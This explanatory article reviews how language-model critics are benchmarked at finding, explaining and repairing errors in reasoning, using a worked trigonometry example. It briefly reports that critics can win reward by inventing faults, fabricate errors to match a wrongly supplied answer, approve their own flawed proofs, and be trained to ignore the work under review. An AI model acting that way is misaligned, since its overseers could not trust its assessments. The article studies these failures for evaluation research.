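# Critic skill in language models: how error detection is measured and whether fine-tuning on critiques can train it

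## What is critic skill, and which tasks does it consist of?

Critic skill is a language model's ability to judge whether a piece of reasoning is sound, find where it goes wrong, explain why, and help correct it. The reasoning may be a solution to a mathematics problem, a proof, a computer program or a summary of a document. The model that assesses the reasoning is the critic, the text it writes is the critique, and the model that wrote the answer is the solver. When a model assesses its own answer, researchers call this self-critique. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition, "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries", which includes finding errors but not correcting them.

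A language model that gets better at solving problems cannot be assumed to have become a better critic, or vice versa, even though a person who knows trigonometry can usually mark a trigonometry paper. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) points out that models that do very well on final answers often fail when researchers probe the underlying reasoning.

### One wrong solution and four tasks

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of model-written solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error, print a short case that shows what a critic has to do. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, solved it in five steps:

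1. Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360°k) for any integer k.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. Therefore n = 28.

Steps 1 and 2 are right. Step 3 leaves out the minus sign in the identity cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. As a result, the cosine of the final answer has the wrong sign, since cos 28° is about 0.88 and cos 568° is about −0.88. The right answer is 360 − 208 = 152.

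The critic's first task is the verdict, a yes-or-no judgement on whether the solution is correct, and here the verdict should be no. Accepting this solution would be a miss, and faulting a correct one would be a false alarm. The second task is to locate the error, which is in step 3. Researchers usually ask only for the earliest wrong step (first-error localisation), because the status of later steps is debatable. Step 4, for example, applies a true rule to a value that is already wrong, and two careful markers could disagree about whether to count it as an error. The third task is the explanation, which here is that the identity lacks a minus sign. The last task is the repair. Cosine has the same value at θ and at 360° − θ, so cos 208° = cos 152° and n = 152. A new answer that a model writes after reading a critique of the old one is called a refinement.

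Zheng and colleagues also print a critique of this solution by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from late 2024. The critique accepts steps 1 and 2, expresses doubt about step 3, and then tests the identity at θ = 30°. Cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2, so the identity fails. The critique gives the correct identity and locates the error in "paragraph 2", which is step 3 because paragraphs are numbered from zero in the collection. It does not reach 152, but the prompt asked only for the error's location.

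### Passing one task and failing the next

A model that can solve the problem can reach a verdict on a solution by comparing final answers. If it gets 152 and the solution's answer is 28, it can reject the solution without checking any of the steps. But this comparison doesn't show where the error is. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reports that models had trouble locating the error in a student's solution even when they were also given the reference solution.

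A critic can also find the right step and give a bad reason. Step 3 correctly says that cosine is symmetric about 180° (its graph to the right of 180° mirrors the graph to the left), but it draws the wrong formula from this. The symmetry implies cos θ = cos(360° − θ). A critic that rejects the solution, points to step 3 and writes "cosine is not symmetric about 180°" has the right verdict and location but the wrong explanation, and anyone who believed it would reject the fact that leads to 152. QwQ-32B-Preview came close to this mistake. Its critique attributes the 360° formula to a symmetry about 360°, before the test at 30° confirms that the step is wrong.

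How often this happens depends on the critic. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review short modules of hardware code, which engineers use to build digital circuits, and audited the reasons for all 1,309 correct rejections. The reason named the real defect in 94% of cases. The strongest reviewers were almost always right for the right reason, so their verdicts are a fair guide to their explanations, at least on single modules of this size, but weak reviewers' verdicts are a poor guide. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, rejected 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but blamed a legal construct elsewhere and never mentioned the reset. If only verdicts count, a critic that rejects nearly everything will get credit for catching most errors, even when it misidentifies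 them. Some benchmarks now score the explanation too. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which covers advanced proofs, a correct verdict earns only half the credit if the faults the critic lists are a poor match for those the experts listed.

A critic can succeed at repair and fail at the other tasks, or the reverse. It may supply the missing minus sign, write cos 208° = −cos 28°, and get stuck because −cos 28° is not yet in the form cos n°. Or it may produce a correct repair without understanding the error, by ignoring the old solution and solving the problem afresh. Mahmud criticizes code repair benchmarks because a model can often rewrite the module from its specification without understanding the original fault. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separated finding from correcting for this reason in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. The models of that time were bad at finding the first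 mistake in a chain of reasoning, but could often correct it once the researchers told them where it was.

A verdict of "correct" can refer to the final answer or to the reasoning. Suppose the solver had used its false identity once more at the end and turned cos 28° into cos 152°. The two sign errors would cancel, and the solution would finish on the right answer. It would pass a check against an answer key, but a critic of the reasoning should reject it. To avoid this confusion, Tyen and colleagues label the answer and the reasoning separately for every chain of reasoning. A critic's score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of correctness it refers to.

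### A notation for the tasks

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) provides a notation for most of the tasks that make up critic skill. The notation uses Q for a question, A for an answer and C for a critique, and defines each task by its inputs and outputs.

| Task | Input → output | On the cosine problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Q → A | Five steps, ending in n = 28 |
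| Judging whether an answer has flaws | Q, A → yes or no | Yes, it has |
| Critiquing | Q, A → C | "Step 3 lacks a minus sign" |
| Judging a critique | Q, A, C → yes or no | Yes, the objection is valid |
| Refining | Q, A, C → new A | A corrected step 3, ending in n = 152 |

The scheme also applies outside mathematics. Saunders and colleagues worked mostly with summaries, but in one of their examples Q is a question about the setting of a story about a quiet king. The answer is a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the setting is a video game, and the refined answer is a medieval kingdom in Minecraft. They also define a variant of refining that leaves out the critique (Q, A → new A). This variant serves as a control, because if a model improves its answer just as much without the critique, the critique contributed nothing.

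In this scheme, the location of an error is part of the text C, whereas Zheng and colleagues make finding it a separate task whose output is the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Saunders and colleagues also make the model produce a criticism even when the answer is perfect, so only the yes-or-no judgement indicates whether there was anything to criticise. In common usage, a critique may also say that nothing is wrong.

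Much of the hope placed in critics depends on the task of judging critiques, because it assumes that confirming a reported error takes less work than finding one. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) builds this assumption into its definition of a critique as a claim plus a "witness", which is evidence that lets a checker with limited resources evaluate the claim. The value θ = 30° is such a witness. A reader who has forgotten trigonometry can type cos 30° and cos 150° into a calculator and see that step 3 is false. If the critique said only "step 3 is wrong", the same reader would have to work through the problem to check it.

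### How developers train a model

Developers build language models in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for non-specialists. In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, and learns to predict how a text continues. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no special training in answering questions or grading answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on chosen example texts, which the model learns to reproduce. To make a critic this way, a developer collects questions, answers and good critiques, and trains the model to write those critiques given the questions and answers. People or a stronger model, called the teacher, can write the examples.

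In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own outputs, so it needs no example text to copy. Each output receives a reward, and training makes outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics problems, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer matches an answer key.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. This takes more computation at the time of use but helps on hard problems. Developers use reinforcement learning, among other methods, to make models better at it. Writing out steps helps critics too, and the trial at 30° was part of such a chain of thought.

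### Critics and process reward models

Researchers often test critics alongside process reward models (PRMs), which also look for faulty steps. A PRM scores each step of a solution, usually with a number and no explanation. For the cosine solution, the output might be 0.97, 0.98, 0.06, 0.41 and 0.03 (invented figures). Researchers locate the error by setting a threshold and taking the first step that scores below it. Zheng and colleagues built a PRM by replacing the part of a language model that produces words with one that classifies steps as right or wrong, so the resulting model cannot write a critique.

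A critic's output is text. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes critique-based models as producing textual feedback instead of scores. This matters in practice because a critic can reason about a step before judging it, and a person can check the written reasoning, which a score alone does not provide.

A PRM's step scores can also reflect something other than soundness. Some developers label the steps for PRM training by estimating how often each step leads to the correct final answer. A false step that usually leads to the correct answer is then labelled as good, and the solution with two cancelling sign errors shows how this can happen. Critics and PRMs overlap in use, though, because a critique can end in a score, which a developer can use in reinforcement learning just like a PRM's score.

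### Why the skill matters

People increasingly have to judge work that they cannot easily check. Training from human feedback depends on people telling good outputs from bad, and Saunders and colleagues warn that if evaluators do not look carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. Even the ProcessBench annotators, who had doctoral-level training in mathematics, hesitated to mark a solution when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, and the researchers eventually gave them reference solutions. A critic reduces the work of checking by pointing to a suspect step and giving a reason.

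Training a model also requires judging its outputs, and an answer key is often not enough. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that a correct final answer can come from faulty logic, and that a proof has no final number to check. They therefore trained a critic to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward for a model that writes them. They observed that a critic rewarded only for predicting the right grade can earn full reward while inventing the faults it lists, so they trained another model to judge critiques.

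Finally, a solver with some critic skill might catch its own mistakes. In an example from Luo and colleagues, PaLM-2-L had to price razors sold under a buy-one-get-one-free offer. It left out the free pack and answered 75 cents each. When prompted to critique that answer, the same model accounted for the free pack and arrived at the correct 25 cents. But Luo and colleagues expected self-critique to be hard, reasoning that a model aware of a flaw would not have produced it in the first place. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws. They then rewarded the model for accurate self-assessment as well as for good proofs. The resulting model improved its proofs over several rounds of checking and rewriting, as graded by the team's own critic.

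## How is the ability to find errors scored?

Researchers score critics at four levels: whether the verdict is right, whether the critic points to the step that is wrong, whether its explanation is sound, and whether the answer improves once a solver acts on the critique. A program can easily check a verdict against an answer key. Checking an explanation takes an expert, or a model used in place of one, so the more informative scores tend to take more work and to be less certain.

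### Verdicts

Two early benchmarks share the name CriticBench, and both score a critique only by whether it correctly judges an answer right or wrong. Luo and colleagues built theirs in 2023 from three existing question sets, GSM8K (school-level word problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and TruthfulQA (questions people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions). Google's PaLM-2 models of several sizes wrote 780,000 answers. Each answer was labeled right or wrong using an answer key or, for programs, unit tests, which run the code and check its output.

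The team kept only about 3,000 of these answers. A random wrong answer often contains an obvious mistake, so they preferred the most common wrong answer to each question and, for code, faulty programs that passed the most unit tests. They also looked for questions that the solver answered inconsistently. For each question outside the coding set, they divided the number of right answers by the number of times the most common wrong answer appeared, and kept questions where this ratio was close to 1. For example, if 64 attempts produced the right answer 30 times and the most common wrong answer 28 times, the ratio would be 1.07 and they would keep the question.

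Each critic wrote an analysis and ended with a verdict. Luo and colleagues scored only the verdict, on the grounds that good reasoning and right conclusions usually go together. Small and medium-sized models performed near chance. PaLM-2-L, the largest PaLM-2 model, did better on the word problems and on TruthfulQA, but reached only 54% on code. When models judged their own answers, accuracy on the word problems rose with model size, but accuracy on TruthfulQA stayed near chance at every size. The researchers suggest that a model can catch an arithmetic slip on a second look, whereas a misconception that led to a wrong answer will also lead to a wrong verdict.

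*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) has a wider range of questions, drawn from 15 sets in mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, code and algorithmic tasks. Eight models wrote the 3,800 answers and 17 models judged them. The initial labels came from answer keys. GPT-4 then looked for cases such as a right answer with wrong reasoning, and people settled the disagreements. Models that solved more problems were generally better critics. One exception was Phi-2, a small model trained largely on textbook-style data, which solved slightly more problems than Vicuna-33B but scored half as much as a critic (26 against 52). Some models misjudged another model's answer to a question they had answered correctly themselves.

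Lin and colleagues scored verdicts with an F1 score for flawed answers. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected answers that really are flawed) and recall (the share of flawed answers that the critic rejects). In their collection 51.6% of the answers are flawed, so a coin toss scores 50.8, which they use as the baseline. But rejecting every answer gives a precision of 51.6% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 68. Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beat that, GPT-3.5 with only one of three prompts. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on critiques, scored 65, less than it would have scored by rejecting every answer. Training on critiques may well work, but this score can't establish that, though Lin and colleagues take it as a sign.

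Even a fair score for verdicts doesn't measure whether the critic's reasons are sound. For *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), graduate students read critiques that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote for 100 competition problems from Lin and colleagues' benchmark. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but about a third of those right verdicts (26.0% of all cases) rested on poor analysis. The critic either rejected a wrong solution without finding the true error or accepted a right solution while alleging a mistake in it. In Mahmud's audit of hardware reviews, 6% of correct rejections rested on poor analysis, which suggests that the share varies a lot with the critic and the material.

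A critic can also get the verdict right by looking only at the final answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the solutions. The study scored these critics by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions rejected and the share of sound solutions accepted. Their mean score rose from 64% to 80% when the prompt included the right answer and certified it as correct.

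The improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the rejection rate rose by 30 percentage points. It did not rise for solutions that reached the right answer through a false step (the estimate is a fall of 8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3). Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the critics false information about the correct answer. When the critics were told that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct, rejections fell by 66 points, to well below the level with no answer supplied. When they were told that a wrong answer was the correct one for a sound solution, rejections rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new rejections the critic invented an error in the middle of the derivation to fit the answer it was given. A benchmark that supplies the right answer therefore measures both the ability to check an argument and the ability to compare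 two answers, and the second can account for most of a high score.

### Locating the first wrong step

Comparing answers is not enough to score a critic that must also name the wrong step. The best-known test of this skill is ProcessBench, the source of the cosine problem. Zheng and colleagues took problems from GSM8K and from three harder sets, MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The researchers then chose 200 solutions with right final answers and 200 with wrong ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for each of the other three sets, for a total of 3,400.

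Three experts marked each solution independently. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, until three agreed on the same step or on "no error". The researchers discarded about 30% of the material because no three of the five experts agreed. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mathematical, logical or conceptual error, or left out a condition or justification that the solution needed.

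Only the earliest error counts, because later steps may merely build on it, as step 4 of the cosine solution does, and whether to call those steps wrong is a matter of convention. Benchmarks that label every step need a rule for such steps. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier false claim as a "load-bearing premise". *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use tools, compares scores with and without carrying errors forward in this way. Scoring only the first error avoids the choice, but it gives a critic no credit for finding a later mistake, even if that mistake did more damage.

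ProcessBench's labels also show why an answer key can't replace an expert. Of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with a right final answer, 259 (51.8%) contained a wrong step. The share was 32.2% for OlympiadBench, 18.8% for MATH and 3.5% for GSM8K. Because an answer key would label all 259 Omni-MATH solutions as sound, a critic that judged the reasoning perfectly would appear to raise 259 false alarms, while a critic that solved each problem and compared final answers could score 100%. The key is a tolerable substitute for expert labels on school-level word problems, but across the two olympiad-level sets it would mislabel 42% of the solutions with right final answers.

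Part of the 51.8% probably comes from counting missing justification as an error, since a solver can guess the answer to an olympiad problem without proving it. Yeadon and colleagues used much stronger solvers and did not count an omitted proof as a false step, but they still found a false step in 24 of 154 physics solutions with the right answer (about 16%).

To score a critic, Zheng and colleagues calculate two shares. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names exactly the right step (call it a), and the other is the share of sound solutions that it clears (b). The benchmark's F1 is their harmonic mean:

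F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

A critic that locates 60% of first errors and clears 90% of sound solutions has an F1 of 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72. A critic that approves everything locates no errors, so it scores 0. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which stays close to the lower one. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct cleared every sound GSM8K solution but located only 7.7% of the errors. Its F1 is 14%, while an ordinary average would be 54%.

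This F1 is a different measure from the F1 in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows four scores for three hypothetical critics on the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions, of which 759 are flawed and 241 are sound. The last critic is the one from the worked example, assuming it accepts every flawed solution whose error it fails to locate.

| Score | Approves everything | Rejects everything | Locates 60%, clears 90% |
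|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy of verdicts | 24% | 76% | 67% |
| Balanced accuracy of verdicts | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| F1 for flawed answers, as in Lin and colleagues | 0% | 86% | 74% |
| F1 for location, as in Zheng and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 72% |

Plain accuracy and the F1 for flawed answers can both rank a critic that rejects everything above one that can tell correct answers from flawed ones. Balanced accuracy is easy to interpret because any critic whose verdicts ignore the solution scores 50%, but it doesn't measure whether the critic can locate an error. The F1 for location requires a critic to recognize correct solutions and locate the errors in flawed ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still reports it for a new process reward model.

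However, two models with the same F1 can make different kinds of mistakes. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o located 46% of the errors and accepted 58% of the correct solutions. A process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels located 36% and accepted 87%. Both have an F1 of about 51%, yet GPT-4o rejects correct solutions about three times as often. For most practical purposes, the two percentages are more useful than their mean, and a paper that reports only the F1 leaves out information a user would want.

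Scoring by exact location also requires more precision than people can always supply. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if they allowed a difference of one step. In ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on 96% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, and these figures exclude the discarded cases. A critic that misses the official step by one may therefore have made a defensible choice. To account for this, Yeadon and colleagues sort the results for flawed solutions by whether the critic named the right step, an earlier one, a later one, or none. A critic that often names an earlier step is finding errors in correct work, while one that often names a later step tends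 to notice an error only through its consequences.

### Grading the explanation

A critique can identify the step that contains the error but give a bad reason, as the one that blamed the symmetry of cosine did. A person or a model has to read the reason to score it. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 for this and gave it a reference critique.

The benchmark covers nine tasks, including translation, summaries, chat, mathematics and code. For each answer, GPT-4-turbo drafted a critique, which human annotators reviewed and revised to produce a reference critique. For mathematics and coding, GPT-4-turbo was given the correct answer before drafting. To score a new critique, GPT-4 reads it alongside the reference, writes out its reasoning and gives a score from 1 to 10, with the reference set at 8.

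Lan and colleagues tested the grader by comparing its marks with those of human experts, using a rank correlation in which 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4-turbo scored 66 with the reference and 47 without it. The human average was 79, so the reference closed more than half of the gap between the unaided model and people. It barely helped a weaker grader, GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 17 with the reference and 16 without. A correlation of 66 is good enough to rank models over thousands of critiques, but the mark for any single critique can still be far off.

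The more serious problem is that GPT-4 drafted the references and gives the scores, while GPT-4-turbo is one of the critics being scored. GPT-4-turbo came out well ahead, with 7.84 for critiques of single answers, while no other model in the main comparison scored above 6.03. GPT-4 was probably the best critic available at the time, but a preference for its own style would also raise its score, and these results can't separate the two effects. Lin and colleagues gave this as a reason for scoring only verdicts. They argued that GPT-4 has its own errors and biases, and that a benchmark relying on its judgement cannot measure its ability to critique.

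Model graders are also known to favour longer texts, but Lan and colleagues found no sign of this when the grader had a short, precise reference to compare against. However, a reference lists only the faults its writers noticed, so a critic may lose marks for finding a real fault they overlooked.

Using a second grader is a partial safeguard. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had two models from different developers score the same critiques together with the revisions that followed. The models picked the same best candidate for 89.5% of prompts and agreed on 78% of the pairs that they did not rate as ties. The ranking is therefore unlikely to reflect one model's quirks, but two models can share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with experts.

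A highly rated critique may not be useful, because the model revising its work may be unable to follow advice that is correct and clear. Kim and colleagues found that a model grader gave higher ratings to critiques from larger critics, but when the same smaller model used them to revise its work, the results improved little more than with critiques from small critics.

### Scoring by repair

Researchers can score a critique by checking whether the answer improves afterward, which avoids grading the critique's text. If the answer improves, the critique presumably helped. Tang and colleagues' benchmark applies this method to 2,093 solutions from eight question sets, about half of them correct. The critic reads the question and the solution, writes a critique and then writes a corrected solution. The score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer.

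A critic that approves everything and repeats the original answer scores 50%. Tang and colleagues tested six models from 2024, which scored between 55% (GPT-4o) and 66% (o1-mini, an early reasoning model). These modest totals combine large gains and losses. On the easier sets, the critics gained 30 to 45 percentage points by correcting wrong solutions, but on two sets of science questions they lost 15 to 30 points by turning right answers into wrong ones. The team therefore reports gains and losses separately.

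One objection to this measure is that a strong reviser can succeed despite a poor critique. In this benchmark the same model critiques and revises, so it could write a few empty remarks about the old solution and then solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues wrote a prompt to discourage this and had another model look for critiques that solved the problem first or failed to address the errors they had named. In a manual review of 100 critiques, 98% followed the required pattern, but a critique can do so without contributing to the correction.

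They also asked each model to answer the questions directly, which gives a better test of whether the models were simply solving the problems afresh. Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct got 67.6% right on its own and 58.7% when it critiqued and corrected someone else's solution. GPT-4o got 58.6% and 55.1%. Four of the six models scored as well or better when they answered directly. The solutions they read evidently influenced them, often for the worse, so they were not simply solving afresh. The results also show that a developer could raise a model's score on this benchmark by training it to ignore the work it was supposed to assess.

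Tang and colleagues also tested three models on wrong solutions only, where copying the solution scores 0%. The models averaged 38% to 42%, with 74% or more on GSM8K and under 20% on OlympiadBench. However, a critic that fails may have missed the error, or it may have found the error but been unable to solve the problem.

A cleaner design uses a separate reviser and keeps it the same throughout. Kim and colleagues did this for writing tasks, where a model grader scores the texts. The reviser was always Qwen3-8B, the first drafts were always the same, with an average score of 72.33, and only the feedback changed:

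| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique written for a different draft | +0.55 |
| The critique written for this draft | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement came from revising a second time, not from the critique. The rest depended on the critique's comments on that particular draft, since a critique of a different draft by the same critic led to less improvement than no critique. The objection is therefore right about raw repair scores, but researchers can answer it by subtracting the gain the same reviser makes without a critique. Saunders and colleagues had already made this control possible in 2022 with a variant of refining that omits the critique. The critic in the last row had trained on this reviser's reactions, which probably made its advice unusually easy for that reviser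 to use. Larger revisers also improved the text more than smaller ones when given the same drafts and critiques. A repair score therefore depends on both the critic and the reviser, so scores from studies with different revisers are weak evidence about the critics.

Lan and colleagues ran a similar comparison for mathematics and code, where an answer key or a set of tests decides the outcome. Averaged over the models they tested, 44% of corrections passed when the reviser had a human-revised critique, 14% when it had none, and 13% when it had its own critique. Revisers succeeding unaided therefore wasn't the main effect, though these were the weaker models of early 2024. The 44% may overstate how much critiques help, because the people and the model that wrote them knew the right answer and could have revealed it. It is harder to explain away the finding that the models' own critiques, on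 average, didn't help them.

A repair score should also count the answers that revision makes worse. *CriticGen* (2026) sorts revised answers into improved, unchanged and degraded. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved 57% of answers and made 27% worse, while the paper's own model improved 73% and made 7% worse. The paper also reports a "non-degradation rate", the share of answers that were improved or unchanged. Like a count of cleared solutions, this rate rewards inaction, since a reviser that never changes a word scores 100%.

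### Problems common to all four

Wrong labels affect every score. When Yeadon and colleagues checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. They dropped others because more than one answer was defensible. One question on metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of load cycles. Both one million and ten million are standard choices, but the key accepts only the answer based on ten million. Zheng and colleagues say that ProcessBench probably contains wrong error locations too, mainly among the olympiad problems. Such mistakes matter little when critics score 50%. But if 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect critic scores about 95%, and differences between critics near that level don't show which one is better.

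Discarding the solutions on which experts disagreed made ProcessBench more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the hardest cases, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), which extends first-error marking to logic and the sciences, the three annotators instead see one another's conflicting labels and reasons, then mark the solution again. This keeps more of the difficult material, at the risk that a confident annotator persuades the others.

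All the benchmarks described so far use natural errors, which models made themselves, but some test sets use errors that somebody inserted on purpose. Zheng and colleagues mention one, MathCheck-GSM, which contains faulty solutions built for GSM8K problems. Inserted errors don't need separate labeling, because whoever planted them knows exactly where they are. But Yeadon and colleagues warn that they may not resemble the errors models make, and a critic might learn to notice signs of tampering instead of the flaw.

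Natural errors also vary in how easy they are to spot. In the collection by Lan and colleagues, annotators classified 75% of the errors in low-quality answers as obvious and 48% of those in high-quality answers as subtle. Luo and colleagues deliberately picked convincing wrong answers. Tang and colleagues took wrong solutions from the strongest model that had failed the question, though they did so because such solutions contain more detail, which gives the critic more to work with. The same critic could therefore score well on one collection and badly on another, and a benchmark full of errors by small models from 2024 may be a poor guide to how well a critic would find a strong solver's errors today.

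A critic's usefulness also depends on the share of solutions that are flawed. Balanced accuracy and the F1 for location don't reflect this because they treat flawed and sound solutions separately. For example, a critic might reject 60% of flawed solutions and 10% of sound ones. On a benchmark of 1,000 solutions, half of them flawed, it rejects 300 flawed and 50 sound solutions, so 86% of its objections are justified. If the 1,000 solutions instead come from a good solver that gets 95% of them right, the same critic rejects 30 flawed and 95 sound ones, and only 24% of its objections are justified. Someone who has to check every objection would soon stop reading them.

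Scores for locating errors depend on how the solution is divided into steps. Some models start a new paragraph after every line of algebra, while others put half a proof into one. Zheng and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new paragraph breaks in all the solutions, and they discarded any whose final answer changed. Longer steps make the task easier because there are fewer to choose from. Scores also depend on where the errors occur. *AgentProcessBench* reports that in two of its sources a large portion of first errors fall in step 1, so a critic that always chose step 1 would locate many of them there, but far fewer in a source where errors come late.

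The number of steps matters even more when a critic, or a process reward model, judges each step separately, because a single false alarm is enough to reject a sound solution. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the critic rejects about 10% of sound solutions with five steps and 33% of those with twenty.

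## How well do models find errors in long reasoning and hard proofs?

Strong models from early 2026 correctly judge more than 80% of olympiad-style proofs written by an older model, but they identify the right step in only about 70%. On research-level proofs, GPT-5.5 missed between a third and a half of the errors that expert referees had reported. A critic can look excellent on one test and nearly useless on another, depending on the solver, the length of the solution and the kind of error.

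### ProcessBench after two years

When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had an average F1 for locating errors of 87.9 over the four problem sets, compared with 71.5 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 61.9 for GPT-4o. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used the same test for a process reward model that writes an analysis of each step before judging it. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8 and the 4-billion-parameter version 74.3, both well above GPT-4o and well below o1-mini.

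Scores on the test still vary widely among small critics, from 26.6 to 75.8 for the process reward models that Zhang and colleagues list. Progress at the top of that group looks slow. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 5.4 points over strong baselines, but this compares their score of 75.8 with a model at 70.4. GenPRM-7B, in the same table, already scored 74.3, which reduces the gain to 1.5 points.

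ProcessBench leaves strong critics little room to improve. In 2024, o1-mini scored 93 on the school-level problems and 82 on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their model with any frontier model from 2026, but even a perfect critic could beat o1-mini by only 12 points on average, and wrong or debatable labels would make part of that difference unreliable.

### Long chains of thought

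The solutions in ProcessBench are fairly short and tidy, while reasoning models produce much longer text, with false starts, checks and changes of plan. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested critics on such text in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* Their dataset, DeltaBench, holds 1,236 chains of thought by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on mathematics, programming, natural science and general reasoning. The chains average about 4,400 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4 divided each chain into sections that cover one subtask each, 16 on average, and annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked every section. Critics had to list all the wrong sections, and their score is the F1 for wrong sections, calculated for each chain and then averaged.

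GPT-4-turbo scored highest on DeltaBench, with 40.8. It found 57% of the wrong sections, and 37% of its objections were justified. Reasoning models had no advantage, and o1-mini, which led on ProcessBench, scored only 19.9. This may be because critics on DeltaBench must find every wrong section, so one that stops at the first error loses most of the credit. These scores are from 2024 and early 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to how current models would do.

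Critics did noticeably worse on reasoning chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The scores of process reward models, which judged one section at a time, varied less with length but were lower overall. Most critics were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. Unlike a calculation, which a reader can check on the spot, a bad strategy may only be recognizable once the reader has seen the whole plan.

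All three solvers were worse at criticising their own chains than each other's. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 36% lower on its own output. This may be partly because R1's mistakes are harder to spot than the other two solvers' mistakes. But differences in how hard mistakes are to spot can hardly explain all three gaps, because the solver with the most obvious mistakes should have found its own chains the easiest to criticise.

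Long chains can also contain false starts that the solver later abandons. A critic that reads only up to the current step may report one of these as the first error. Zhang and colleagues also show their model the later steps, along with its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In their analysis, a critic without the later steps placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases, and adding those steps cut this to 15.7%.

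### Olympiad solutions by strong solvers

The solutions in ProcessBench came from open models of 2024. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the best models of autumn 2025. It has 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, to 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Most of the problems call for a proof or another open-ended answer. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, marked every step with the official solutions at hand, which took more than 500 hours in total.

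The annotators marked strictly, counting a step as wrong if it cited a lemma without adequate support or was derived from an earlier mistake. Under this rule, step 4 of the cosine solution would be wrong. The annotators judged 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics on three tasks: judging every step, judging the solution as a whole, and naming the first error. As in ProcessBench, each score below is the harmonic mean of the share of sound items the critic accepted and the share of flawed items it rejected. In the last column, the second share is the flawed items in which the critic located the first error.

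| Critic | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
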